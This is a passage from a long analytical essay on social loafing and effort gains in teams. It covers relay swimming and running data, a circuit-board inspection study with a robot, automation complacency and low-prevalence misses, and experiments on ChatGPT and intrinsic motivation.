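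Other researchers have used or measured smaller advantages for relay starts. Neugart and Richiardi used a figure of about 0.6 seconds, based on estimates from experts and coaches. In *Comparison of Starts and Turns between Individual and Relay Swimming Races*, Qiu, De la Fuente and colleagues (2021) used video from a European junior championship to time the starts. Swimmers left the block 0.69 seconds after the signal in individual races and 0.29 seconds after their teammate's touch in relays, an advantage of 0.40 seconds.

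Suppose the last swimmer in a relay is 0.70 seconds faster than in an individual race. Whether that swimmer tried harder depends on how much time is deducted for the faster relay start.

| Start advantage deducted | Origin of the figure | Difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | Measured in juniors by Qiu and colleagues | 0.30 s faster in the relay |
| 0.48 s | 100 m correction in Skorski's study, according to Hüffmeier and Krumm | 0.22 s faster |
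| 0.60 s | Estimate used by Neugart and Richiardi | 0.10 s faster |
| 0.73 s | Correction in the abstract by Skorski and colleagues | 0.03 s slower |

Both Hüffmeier's group and the economists find that last swimmers do best relative to their individual times. This looks like extra effort at the end of the relay if the correction deducts little, and like slacking at the beginning if it deducts a lot.

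A deduction of 0.73 seconds is too large. Swimmers spend about that long on the block in an individual race, so the deduction would be right only if relay swimmers left the block the instant their teammate touched the wall. The juniors left 0.29 seconds after the touch. They reached the 15-metre mark 0.39 seconds sooner in relays than in individual races, almost exactly the time they saved on the block, so the flying start gave them no further advantage in the air or under water. Senior swimmers may change over faster, and Hüffmeier and Krumm put their advantage at 0.42 to 0.52 seconds.

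It is less clear that Skorski and colleagues deducted that much. According to Hüffmeier and Krumm, Skorski and colleagues added 0.48 seconds over 100 metres and 0.45 over 200. The two accounts would agree if 0.73 seconds was the full reaction time in an individual race and Skorski and colleagues subtracted about a quarter of a second from it for the changeover, but their abstract describes simply adding 0.73 seconds.

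In their 2018 reply, Hüffmeier and Krumm first object that a single constant is cruder than each swimmer's own reaction times, which they had used in 2012. That is true, but their own later estimates for men over 100 metres range from 0.455 to 0.524 seconds. If the constant was 0.48 seconds, it could hardly have hidden a gain of a fifth of a second in the last position, so the absence of a difference must have another explanation.

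Hüffmeier and Krumm's objections to the sample are stronger. Only 144 of the 778 races were Olympic, and the rest included national championships, where swimmers can qualify for international events through the individual race but usually not through the relay. Skorski and colleagues also pooled positions 2 to 4, which would dilute a gain concentrated in the last position. Hüffmeier and Krumm point out that Skorski and colleagues themselves reported a small positive effect in the Olympic 100-metre races after the correction.

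Part of the original claim is still uncertain. In a later and larger analysis by Hüffmeier's group, swimmers with the best incentives gained 0.008 seconds in position 2, 0.031 in position 3 and 0.202 in position 4. These gains depend on a correction for the start advantage, and the group's estimates of that advantage for men over 100 metres have margins of error of 0.06 to 0.09 seconds. An error of that size could easily erase a gain of 0.008 seconds. Timing more races doesn't help, because a mistake in the correction shifts every swimmer in that position by the same amount. Hüffmeier and Krumm acknowledge that the results for positions 2 and 3 depend on how the correction is made. The gain in position 4 is more reliable.

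### Gains in medal races, losses in the rest

The figures in hundredths of a second come from *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, in which Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the economists' 302,576 performances. They found effort gains after the first leg only when a team had a realistic chance of a medal and the swimmers valued the relay as much as the individual race. Under other conditions, after adjusting for the start, swimmers were slower in relays than alone at every position.

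Those favourable conditions are rare. The economists' data contain 3,785 performances from the Olympics and other major international championships, just over 1% of the total, and not all of those swimmers had a good chance of a medal. In the largest collection of real races, therefore, swimmers were slower in teams under most conditions. A national relay may offer less to win, and swimmers may sensibly save energy for an individual final, so the slower times need not mean that people loaf because the team hides their effort.

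Even in medal races, the gain is small. For a man who swims 100 metres in 50 seconds, 0.2 seconds is 0.4%. By contrast, students in the shouting experiments produced about a quarter less sound when they believed that five others were shouting with them. Elite swimmers are already close to their limit in an individual final, so they have little room to improve, and the size of their gain is almost no guide to how much more effort a bored clerk might make in a team.

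### Position, relative strength or a missed medal

Coaches tend to put stronger swimmers first and last in a relay, so an apparent effect of position could come from differences between the swimmers. In a second study with 228 participants, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues found that swimming order, rather than rank within the team, explained the rise in effort. Hüffmeier, Schleu and Nohe (2020) then used a within-person analysis, which removes stable differences between swimmers, and position still predicted the gains.

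*Predicting performance in 4 x 200-m freestyle swimming relay events* (Wu, Babaei and colleagues, 2021) analysed 716 relay swims from the finals of 14 international competitions, after adjusting the flying starts to match individual reaction times. Unlike the earlier work, this study, by an independent team, found no significant effect of relay position. But the lowest-ranked member of a team swam 0.62 seconds faster than expected, compared with the highest-ranked member.

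The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. Wu and colleagues used each swimmer's best individual time of the season as the baseline, while Hüffmeier's group mostly used a race at the same championship. Wu and colleagues also did not separate teams by their chance of a medal. But the same-championship baseline leaves out most of the weaker members of a relay team, who gained the most in Wu's data, because a country can normally enter only two swimmers in an individual event at the major championships.

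A randomised experiment supports the idea that weaker members try harder. In *Racing with superior and inferior team-members*, 105 sports students pedalled an exercise bike as hard as they could for one minute, first alone and then in teams of three whose result depended on the weakest member. Before the second trial, the researchers told students, at random and regardless of the truth, that they were either the weaker or the stronger member. Only those who believed they were the weaker member improved. Because the roles were assigned at random, differences between the students in each role can't explain the result. The experiment also suggests a way to reconcile the swimming studies, because both the last swimmer and the weakest cyclist have reason to think that the team's result depends on them.

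*Run for the team* (Schleu, Mojzisch and Hüffmeier, 2019) compared the individual and relay performances of 397 runners over 400 metres at major championships. As in swimming, runners in later positions did better in the relay than individually if their team had a high chance of a medal. But the gains were smaller in the last position, which *Run for the team* describes as unexpected. This fits the theory poorly, because the last runner should feel the hardest to replace.

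Hüffmeier, Torka and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended that study in *Team- or Reward-Induced Effort Gains in Track and Field Relays?*. This time, runners showed effort gains only if their relay had a high medal chance and they had not been successful in the individual competition. The FLoRA Replication Atlas lists the outcome as mixed. Hüffmeier worked on both studies, so the replication was not independent.

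If being needed by teammates were enough, individual medallists should also speed up for the relay. Only the unsuccessful runners did, which suggests they were chasing a reward they had missed and the relay was their remaining chance of it. Part of the pattern could also be statistical. Some runners who failed individually had an off day, and they would tend to run faster next time with or without a team. But an off day can't easily explain why the gain required a good chance of a medal, so the reward probably matters too.

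### What turns losses into gains

The meta-analysis by Torka and colleagues combined laboratory and field research and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. Their Team member Effort Expenditure model extends the Collective Effort Model by adding the effort a person puts in alone as an explicit baseline. Effort below the baseline counts as a loss and effort above it counts as a gain, so one theory has to predict both.

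Among the conditions that mattered, dispensability and the chance to compare oneself with others determined whether people's effort fell below the baseline or rose above it. Torka and colleagues had also predicted that effort would depend on how meaningful the task was and on whether the team already existed or had been formed by researchers for the study, but they found neither difference. This suggests that the laboratory results may carry over to real work better than critics of the loafing experiments think, wherever the work is equally dispensable. Critics often object that strangers doing pointless tasks tell us little about real teams, but if those features explained the results, effort should have differed in these two comparisons.

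The total of 320,632 participants makes the evidence look broader than it is. Most of them probably come from the swimming database, whose 302,576 performances would make up 94% of the total. The number of effects, 622, better indicates how much research the analysis covers.

Publication bias is harder to judge. Researchers preparing a meta-analysis of effort gains and losses requested unpublished results through SIOP, the professional society for organisational psychologists, in *Call for unpublished Data*. Such an appeal can recover some missing studies, but only from people who kept their data and are willing to send it, and it can't show how many are still missing. As with the 1993 results, selective publication could make the conditions seem to matter more than they do. In this meta-analysis, the bias might not show in the overall average, because a bias towards gains and a bias towards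 losses could cancel out.

The optimistic reading comes from a review by Hüffmeier and colleagues, who argue that group members in the field often put in more effort instead of loafing. The review draws on field studies and on vignette studies, in which people judge a described situation instead of acting in it. Several of the reviewers also ran the relay studies and the meta-analysis, so the review isn't independent support for that work.

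The lack of loafing in championship relay finals shows that loafing is not inevitable, but these races have nearly everything that should, in theory, prevent it. Officials time each leg, so each swimmer's effort can be identified. Nobody can swim a teammate's leg, and people train for years to win the reward. The theory predicts both this result and the loafing found in experiments where students shouted anonymously, so the two are consistent. Olympic finalists are no more typical of people at work than those students were. Most jobs lie somewhere between the two, and the slower relay times at lesser events suggest that people don't try harder just because they are outside the laboratory.

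### Teams at work

Evidence from ordinary jobs is thinner. *Effort Gains in Occupational Teams* reports two studies, one of 137 employees from an online panel and one of 70 people in software companies. Participants recalled three occasions when they had worked alone and three when they had worked in a team, and rated their effort on each. In both studies, they reported working harder in the team when they felt their own contribution was indispensable. Competition with teammates had no significant overall effect.

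This agrees with the relay studies about what affects effort, but the method relies on people's ratings of their own effort, which tend to miss losses and so favour gains. Memory is another problem, since someone who remembers a project as a success may also remember being essential to it and working hard. Among the software employees, indispensability predicted effort and competition did not, but the difference between the two effects was not significant, so the data don't establish that being needed matters more than competing.

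Lount and Wilk (2014), in *Working Harder or Hardly Working?*, measured employees' performance instead of relying on their memories. Employees did better in a group than alone when the workplace publicly posted each person's performance, and worse when it did not. This is the closest workplace parallel to the 1981 shouting experiment, in which loafing disappeared once students believed that the experimenters could measure each voice. The workplace result goes further, because posting was associated with better performance than working alone, not only with the absence of loafing.

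Lount and Wilk attribute this to social comparison. A posted list lets people see where they stand among their colleagues, whereas a private record would only let a manager evaluate them. Publicity may not always help. Neugart and Richiardi describe one experiment in which relay swimmers went faster when they knew their times would be announced, and another in which the announcement made no difference. Many such experiments had fewer than 30 participants, so neither result is secure.

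Posting also works only on what an employer can count. An employer can easily list how many items each inspector checked, but usually doesn't know at the time which faults the inspector missed. A posted ranking could therefore push people to check faster but not more carefully.

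## Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In 2023, Cymek and colleagues tested whether people loaf when a robot inspects first. They planted the faults, so they knew exactly which ones each person missed, which an employer usually can't know. None of their measures of effort showed a difference between people working after the robot and people working alone. In the last quarter of the session, however, people working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five faults it had missed, while people working alone found 4.23 of the same five. The reports of slacking rest on this one comparison. Gizmodo covered the study as evidence that humans slack off when they work with robots, and Robohub asked whether people get lazier when robots help.

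### What the students did

The analysis covers 42 students aged 22 to 30, who took part for course credit. Each inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, four at a time, for cracked capacitors, scratches and bad soldering. These came in four blocks of 80 images, with 24 faults per block. The images were blurred except inside a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board a person uncovered and how long that took.

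Before they began, all the students watched an industrial robot arm called Panda hold a webcam over a tray of boards. It appeared to inspect them, but the researchers had scripted its results. They told 20 students that they were in a team with Panda and would double-check its work. On these students' screens, red marks surrounded all 72 faults in the first three blocks, but only 19 of the 24 faults in the fourth. The other 22 students saw no marks and understood that Panda was inspecting a different set of boards.

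Both groups therefore worked beside a robot. They differed in whether they saw its marks, whether they thought of the job as a double check, and whether a picture of Panda and talk of a team reminded them of a partner. The robot finished its part in 30 minutes, and the experimenter then switched it off. By the fourth block it had probably been off for at least half an hour, so its physical presence is unlikely to have affected the results in that block.

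The set-up has several features that the Collective Effort Model links to loafing. The second check was largely redundant, the result belonged to the team, and the robot was very good at the task. Cymek and colleagues preregistered the study and predicted that people working after the robot would uncover less of each board and spend less time on it, that both effects would grow during the session, and that these people would miss more faults as a result.

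### The effort results

People in both groups uncovered, on average, between 87.5% and 92.0% of the board. The groups did not differ significantly in the area they uncovered (p = .395) or the time they took (p = .708). Both groups sped up with practice, from about 19 seconds per image in the first block to about 11 in the last two, and the gap between them did not detectably widen. Afterwards, both groups agreed that they had put in a lot of effort, done a good job and felt responsible for the task, with no significant differences between them.

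These null results are weaker than they look. Converted to an effect size, the difference in area is about d = 0.27, plus or minus about 0.6. That range includes 0.44, the average loafing effect in the 1993 meta-analysis. The area measure also had little room to vary, since almost everyone uncovered nearly all of the area.

Cymek and colleagues also limited both formal comparisons of effort to the first three blocks, when the robot's marks were complete, although they compared fault detection only in the fourth, which contained the five unmarked faults. They describe average search times as about equal in the two groups, but nobody has reported a test of whether the team group searched less in the fourth block.

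The moving square may have made ordinary loafing difficult. On a normal screen, a tired inspector can glance at a board and move on. Here, inspectors had to sweep the mouse across the board to see more than a blur, and people can keep sweeping out of habit while their attention drifts. The recordings would then show steady effort even if an inspector had stopped looking properly.

### How strong is the detection result?

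The solo workers found about 93 of 110 faults (22 people with five faults each), and the team group found 66 of 100, so they missed about 15% and 34% respectively. The comparison is fair because both groups faced the same five faults on the same boards. Those faults don't seem unusually hard, since solo workers found about 80% of all faults in the session. But five faults per person is a coarse measure, and a different five might have given a different gap.

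Cymek and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney U test, which uses the ranking of scores instead of their averages. They report Z = −1.83 and p = .029, but these figures don't match. A Z of −1.83 gives p = .067 on the usual two-sided test, which counts a difference in either direction, and .034 on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. The reported effect size, r = .292, suggests that the size of Z should be 1.89, because this kind of r is Z divided by the square root of the number of participants, and 0.292 × √42 = 1.89. That value gives a one-sided p of .029, matching the reported figure, and a two-sided p of .058.

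So the published p-value appears to be one-sided, though the paper doesn't label it that way. Cymek's later image-search study also pairs a Z of −1.81 with p = .035, which is the one-sided value. A one-sided test is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the result misses the conventional significance threshold on a two-sided test, which most readers will assume was used.

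Welch's t-test, which compares averages and allows for unequal spread, is also a reasonable test and gives a more favourable result, with a two-sided p of about .03 from the published figures. It takes account of how far apart the scores are, so a few very low scores influence it more. The evidence is borderline, and whether it counts as significant depends on the test used.

The effect size is d = 0.73, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large. Based on the U statistic, a randomly chosen solo worker would do better than a randomly chosen member of the team group about 66 times in 100, counting ties as half.

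Scores also varied much more in the team group, with a standard deviation of 1.59 compared with 0.92 for solo workers. Perhaps a few people stopped looking carefully while the rest inspected as well as the solo workers. If three of the 20 had each found three more faults, the team average would have been 3.75 and the gap about half as large. The average difference of one fault per person therefore doesn't show that working after a robot affects everyone.

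If the true effect were 0.3, a study would need about 180 people per group to find it reliably. A study with 42 people in all would reach two-sided significance only about one time in six, and only when its sample showed an effect at least twice as large as the real one. Detection was also one of seven outcomes, alongside area, time and four questionnaire ratings, which made it more likely that at least one would reach significance by chance.

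The wide intervals also mean the data can't establish that working after the robot affected detection and effort differently, even though only the effect on detection was statistically significant. The estimates are 0.73 for detection and 0.27 for area, the measure of effort, each with a margin of about 0.6.

### Two names on the sign-up list

Cymek and colleagues advertised the two conditions separately to the university's participant pool, as a "Human–robot-collaboration study" and a "Visual-inspection study", so that people would know in advance whether they would work with a robot. They don't report assigning anyone at random. Students who choose a study of visual inspection may be more patient with fine detail than students who are curious about robots. That would produce a difference in the direction the researchers found.

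A skill test before the experiment could have ruled this out, but there wasn't one. The first three blocks can't replace it, because the robot had already marked every fault for the team group. So only the fourth block compares how well the two groups find faults, and that comparison can't separate the robot's effect from an existing difference between the groups.

The exclusions are less worrying. Cymek and colleagues removed two people, both from the team group, under rules they had set in advance. One worked regularly with electronics. The other had marked every fault the robot had marked and found none it had missed, so excluding her narrowed the gap between the groups.

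### Other reasons to miss a fault

If the difference is real, automation complacency, or relaxing because the robot has been reliable so far, would explain it even if teamwork played no part. By the fourth block, the team group had searched 240 images without finding anything the robot hadn't marked. Cymek and colleagues themselves suggest that people became less suspicious after this perfect run.

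One objection is that the students had only one task, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. But machine-made marks can mislead people in a plain search task too. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) notes that computer marks on breast X-rays help people find cancers when the marks are right and hinder them when the marks are wrong. In her experiment, people missed fewer cancers overall if they searched before seeing the marks. A computer mark on an X-ray isn't a teammate in any ordinary sense, so this kind of error doesn't require a team.

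Another possible explanation is that unmarked faults were rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the best-known demonstration, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In the circuit-board study, solo workers had something to find in 84 of the 320 images, or about one in four. People working after the robot had something to find in at most five, or fewer than one in 60. Even within the fourth block, they had five unmarked faults to find, while solo workers had 24.

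The rise in misses from 15% to 34% is about what one might expect from that research, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. In one leading model, the rare-target effect occurs because people give up sooner on images where they find nothing and need stronger evidence before they report a target. The level search times are evidence against early quitting, at least in the first three blocks. A stricter standard of evidence would not affect search time or area. It should reduce false alarms, but Cymek and colleagues did not include these among their outcomes. Their data are public, so another researcher could check whether people in the team group marked fewer sound components as faulty.

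The marks could also have encouraged people to stop searching early. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses early quitting as a possible reason that computer marks help radiologists less than expected. The level search times are also evidence against early quitting in the circuit board study, with the same gap in the fourth block.

Cymek and colleagues prefer the explanation that people looked at the faults without processing what they saw. They cite a 2012 experiment by Manzey and others in which people working with an automated assistant opened the information that would have revealed an error, missed the error anyway, and afterwards had no idea what they had read. In a 2007 study, most of the pilots scanned a display of the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Looking without processing would explain how someone could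 sweep a mouse over 90% of a board and miss a crack, but it doesn't explain why they were inattentive. Loafing, complacency and the rarity of faults could each be the cause.

### Which of these is lost motivation?

Social loafing is by definition a loss of motivation, but complacency is harder to classify. A student who trusts the robot and relaxes is trying less, which fits the Collective Effort Model, since further effort seems to add nothing. But the student relaxes because they believe the robot is accurate, and that belief is fairly sound, since it marked 91 of the 96 faults. The same student might relax just as much with a spell-checker, without any sense of sharing work, so it makes sense to count complacency as reduced effort but not as social loafing.

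Applying a stricter standard for calling something a fault is different from trying less, because an inspector can do it while concentrating hard. If the rarity of faults explains the result, it would be wrong to describe these students as slacking.

Recent research makes that distinction less clear. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked people whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Mind wandering was associated with lower accuracy, and in most of the analyses it accounted for the rare-target effect better than rarity did. People may therefore miss rare targets partly because they get bored. Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering.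 Their experiment randomised target rarity but not mind wandering, so the causal role of mind wandering is less certain. People whose minds wander during a dull task also haven't necessarily decided to leave the work to a partner.

Incentives also affect how often people miss rare targets. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), found that rewarding people for finding rare targets reduced the tendency to miss them. In one experiment by Kunar and colleagues, people who read about the medical importance of breast screening missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral text (d = 0.87). They became more willing to report a cancer, but not detectably better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. In another experiment, signing a pledge to do one's best made no detectable difference when people searched breast X-rays, though it had reduced misses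 in a letter search. These studies had 20 people per condition and no preregistration, so the effect sizes are doubtful. But they show that encouragement can reduce misses that lack of motivation didn't cause, so a successful incentive wouldn't prove that people had been unmotivated.

### What the related experiments add

The first experiment on loafing with a robot, *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), had people put set numbers and colours of cotton balls into gift bags while doing a second task. Each person did this once with a separate output and once with an output shared with a human or robot partner. Neither the type of partner nor sharing the output affected performance, but people reported the least effort when they shared the work with the robot.

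This pattern is hard to reconcile with the circuit-board study, where performance differed but self-rated effort did not. It also fits poorly with research on human groups, where self-reports usually understate loafing. People rated the robot's performance as worse than the human partner's, and the Collective Effort Model predicts that people try harder beside a weak partner. Each study has one suggestive result, but the results are on different outcomes, so neither confirms the other.

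The strongest evidence for loafing in double checks comes from people working with other people. In the simulated chemical plant that Cymek and Manzey described in 2022, participants who saw a highly reliable partner's ratings checked less and less over time and also missed more faults than people working alone, as the theory of loafing predicts. Participants had three tasks at once, but those who cut their checking did not put more effort into the task for which they alone were responsible, so they seem to have done less overall.

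The chemical task may have produced a clear effect when the circuit-board task did not because its participants were busier, which is when complacency is most likely, and because its alerts were harder to verify. A partner's alert told participants only that a product was deficient, so they had to check every measurement again to confirm it, whereas they could verify a red square around a crack in a second. Like the robot study, the chemical study can't separate loafing from learned trust.

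In another set of experiments that Cymek reviews, people searched ultrasonic images of a copper component for cracks and pores. Researchers told only one group beforehand that the first inspector was highly experienced. That inspector had found only 66% of the flaws, and the two groups detected about the same number. People may respond more to a partner's actual mistakes than to what they are told about the partner, which gives some support to trust rather than team labels as the explanation.

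Searches have found no direct replication, from 2024 to 2026, of the circuit-board experiment with a robot. The closest is the second experiment in Cymek's 2024 study, which used the same number of images and blocks and the same kind of moving square, but with a supposed human partner and random assignment. The partner's marks were again complete for three blocks. The fourth block had no marks, and everyone had the same nine targets to find. Second inspectors found 3.05 of them and solo workers found 3.21.

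Those second inspectors did not do clearly worse than solo workers, which counts against the idea that a perfect run of marks makes people careless. But unmarked targets in the last block were also now as common for second inspectors as for solo workers, so the result is what one would expect if rarity had caused the gap in the robot study. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than solo workers (0.42 compared with 1.58 per person), a sign of the stricter standard that rarity produces. They did not search less of each image as the session went on, and may have searched slightly more in the last block, which Cymek attributes to their noticing the partner's misses.

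That reading is tentative. With 19 people per group, the difference in detection is about d = 0.07 with a margin of error of more than 0.6, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable loss. The search was also much harder, since solo workers found about a third of the targets instead of four-fifths, and people may treat a human partner differently from a robot.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

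The two groups in the original comparison differed in several ways. A better experiment would keep both groups, assign people at random, and add groups that each differ in one main way.

| Added group | What changes | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Solo search with rare faults | No marks and no partner, and only the five faults to find | About 3.3 found: rarity is enough to explain the misses |
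| Marks from a tool | The same marks, with no mention of a team or a shared result | About 3.3 found: the misses don't require a team |
| Robot that errs in training | People see it miss several faults before they start | About 4.2 found: trust in the robot matters |
| Personal score | People working after the robot expect to see how many of its misses they caught | About 4.2 found: motivation may matter |

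The last group follows *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), an earlier study by Cymek where people monitored an automated system alone or in pairs. Members of pairs who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. When they expected individual feedback, they did about as well as those working alone. Feedback after the session doesn't change what people see on the screen, so this is good evidence that motivation affected performance in those human pairs.

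In the robot study, researchers should tell some people working alone, as well as some working with the robot, to expect a personal score. If the score helps both groups equally, it is a general incentive and does not show that working in a team had lowered anyone's motivation. Researchers should also count false alarms, to check whether people who report more faults are searching better or are just more willing to report them. To find out whether people process what they uncover, researchers could occasionally ask which component had just been inside the square.

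With 180 people in each of seven groups, the study would need about 1,260 participants. It could run online, since the physical robot had finished its work well before the only block that mattered. Choosing how many faults the robot should miss is harder. Five per person gives a noisy score, but more would make misses less rare and teach people that the robot makes mistakes.

### Would the effect be larger in a factory?

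Cymek and colleagues argue that laboratory studies may understate loafing because participants assume that someone is observing and analysing their behaviour. They tried to reduce this feeling by keeping the experimenter from seeing people's screens and by using a mouse-controlled square, which is less obtrusive than an eye-tracking camera. But the students still knew they were in a study, and all of them had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. According to Robohub, Onnasch says the loss of motivation tends to be "much greater" in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback, and Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers.

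The argument fits the shouting experiments, in which people didn't loaf when they could be evaluated. It explains the flat effort results well, but the detection result less well. If students kept up their effort because they felt watched, they presumably also wanted to find the faults, yet they missed more of them. This suggests a cause that people can't easily control even when they're trying to do well, such as attention or expectations about how often faults occur.

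Research on human groups doesn't clearly support the argument either. In the 1993 meta-analysis, the average loafing effect was smaller in the field than in the laboratory, though the tasks and incentives also differed. A factory inspector may have fewer people watching than a laboratory participant does, but more to lose if a faulty board reaches a customer.

Misses could still be more common at work, for reasons other than motivation, because real targets are often much rarer than the planted ones. Breast screening, for example, finds three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss rare targets, so experience doesn't remove the problem.

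Airports also use a method that could make a field test possible. Their X-ray systems insert fake threats into images of real luggage, mainly to keep screeners used to finding threats. A manufacturer could mix boards with known faults with those a robot has passed, and count how many faulty boards its inspectors catch when they can see the robot's marks and when they can't. The planted faults would have to be few, because each one makes faults less rare and so weakens one of the effects the test is meant to measure.

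## Interest and boredom after writing with ChatGPT

Research on mind wandering suggests that bored inspectors may overlook rare faults, but the circuit-board study did not measure how interesting people found the work. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, asked about interest and boredom directly in four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did short office tasks with or without ChatGPT. The main comparison tested how people feel when they do a task alone just after doing a different one with AI, which may not be how they feel while using AI. Braun (2025) made a broader claim in the Fortune article *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*, writing that the boost "comes at the cost of motivation".

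### Two tasks in a row

Participants did two tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming ideas, drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. In the main comparison, one group used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while the other group did both alone. According to Gülen's (2025) trade press summary, *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?*, participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom after each task, and independent judges scored the work. The last experiment also included people who worked alone first and then with AI, and people who used AI both times.

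ChatGPT improved the first piece of work in every task the summaries describe. The posts were more engaging. The performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone, and the emails were more encouraging and empathetic.

*Research*, the team's article for Harvard Business Review, reports that when people moved from the AI-assisted task to the unaided one, their intrinsic motivation dropped by an average of 11% across the studies and their boredom rose by 20%. Both ratings stayed relatively steady among people who worked alone throughout.

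Later papers sometimes leave out when motivation fell. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites Wu and colleagues as finding that AI assistance decreased intrinsic motivation. A reader could easily take this to mean that people were less interested while ChatGPT was helping them.

### How big is an 11% fall?

A percentage change in a questionnaire score depends on where the scale starts. Suppose people rate their motivation 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7 after the first task and 4.45 after the second, an 11% fall, while their boredom goes from 2.5 to 3.0, a 20% rise. If the same scale ran from 0 to 6, the same answers would give a 14% fall and a 33% rise. Boredom changes by slightly fewer points than motivation, and its percentage is larger only because it started lower.

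Converting the 0.55-point drop to an effect size requires the standard deviation of the ratings. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports standard deviations between 1.21 and 1.66 for 7-point ratings of intrinsic motivation for creative work. If the ratings in the ChatGPT experiments varied about as much, the drop would be a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. That is only a guess at the order of magnitude, but it suggests an effect of ordinary size for social psychology.

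How to interpret a fall in ratings also depends on the starting level. Imagine that both groups would rate solo work at 5.0, and that using ChatGPT lifts the AI group's rating of the first task to 5.6. When that group then works alone, its rating falls 11% to 5.0, the same as the other group's. AI has made the first task more enjoyable without making the second less so. If instead both groups start at 5.0 and the AI group falls 11% to 4.45, solo work has become less appealing to them. Comparing the two groups after the second task would distinguish these cases, but the widely quoted percentages don't include that comparison.

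The harmless version is plausible because some experiments have found that people enjoy a task more with AI. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), ChatGPT raised knowledge workers' enjoyment of their task by 0.47 standard deviations, as reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026).

### Control rose while interest fell

Using ChatGPT lowered people's sense of control, the feeling that they were the ones doing the work. When they went back to working alone, their sense of control recovered but their motivation fell.

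The usual explanation does not fit this result well. Gülen explains the result with self-determination theory, which holds that people stay interested in an activity if it gives them autonomy, competence and a connection to others. *Research* also describes control as a key component of intrinsic motivation. If control were the main influence here, motivation should have risen when people got control back. Braun reports that the researchers traced the dip to workers feeling that they were not fully in charge, but the dip came when people felt more in charge than before.

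The theory could still hold if something else outweighed the gain in control. The team suggests that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most stimulating, and that people notice the contrast when they return to solo work. But the solo task still had all its demanding parts, so by that reasoning it should have been the more stimulating of the two. A simpler possibility is that people liked having less to do.

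Participants' ratings of control rose, which rules out the explanation that they had merely become tired or irritable and marked everything down.

### Contrast, switching and guesswork

The people who worked alone throughout also did two tasks. If both groups did the same tasks in the same order, neither the passing of time nor the change of task can explain the difference between them. But only the AI group switched how it worked, and that switch could explain the difference. The last experiment helps test this because some people switched in the opposite direction, from working alone to working with AI. The table shows what four explanations predict for motivation in each case.

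| Explanation | AI first, then alone | Alone first, then AI |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI makes later solo work duller | Falls | No change |
| People compare each task with the last, and AI makes work easier | Falls | Rises |
| AI-assisted work is less interesting in itself | Rises | Falls |
| Any change in the way of working puts people off | Falls | Falls |
| Result according to Gülen | Falls | Falls |

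Gülen writes that moving from solo work to AI also reduced control and motivation, "though in different ways". If that is right, contrast with an easier task cannot fully explain the results, because people who were about to get help should then have become more interested. The only explanation in the table that fits both results by itself is that people dislike changing how they work. A combination would also fit: AI-assisted work may be a little dull and also leave people less keen on what follows. The people who used AI twice could help to decide between these explanations. Their motivation should have been similar to that of people who worked alone twice if changing is the problem, but lower on both tasks if AI-assisted work is dull.

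In its advice to managers, *Research* recommends starting the day with demanding solo work and moving to AI-supported tasks later. But by Gülen's account, motivation fell when people worked in that order. The article also warns of disengagement and burnout over time, which goes well beyond ratings that people gave after two short tasks.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. Someone who writes a post with ChatGPT, rates how interested they were, then has to work without it and answer the same questions again can probably work out what the study is about. People who worked alone both times had no reason to think of AI, so the group that showed the drop also had the clearest hint. The rise in control doesn't rule this out, because many people would predict that losing a helpful tool makes someone feel more in charge but more bored.

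Researchers could easily test these possibilities. One group could start with an easy task that involves no AI, such as editing a colleague's good draft, to see whether ease alone makes the next task feel dull. Another group could choose whether to stop using ChatGPT. People in the experiments had no choice, and being told to stop using a tool may be more annoying than deciding to stop.

### Did the second piece of work get worse?

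If people had stopped caring about the second task, which they did without AI, their work might have been worse too. Gülen reports that earlier AI use did not improve work on this task, and that in some cases the work was slightly worse than that of people who had never used AI. This is only weak evidence that lower motivation led to worse work, though a short writing task may leave little room for a bored person to do badly.

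*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a clearer drop, based on what people did rather than how they felt. In one of its experiments, people answered reading-comprehension problems with or without AI, and then everyone worked unaided. People who had used AI solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped problems more often. The same happened in earlier experiments with mathematics problems.

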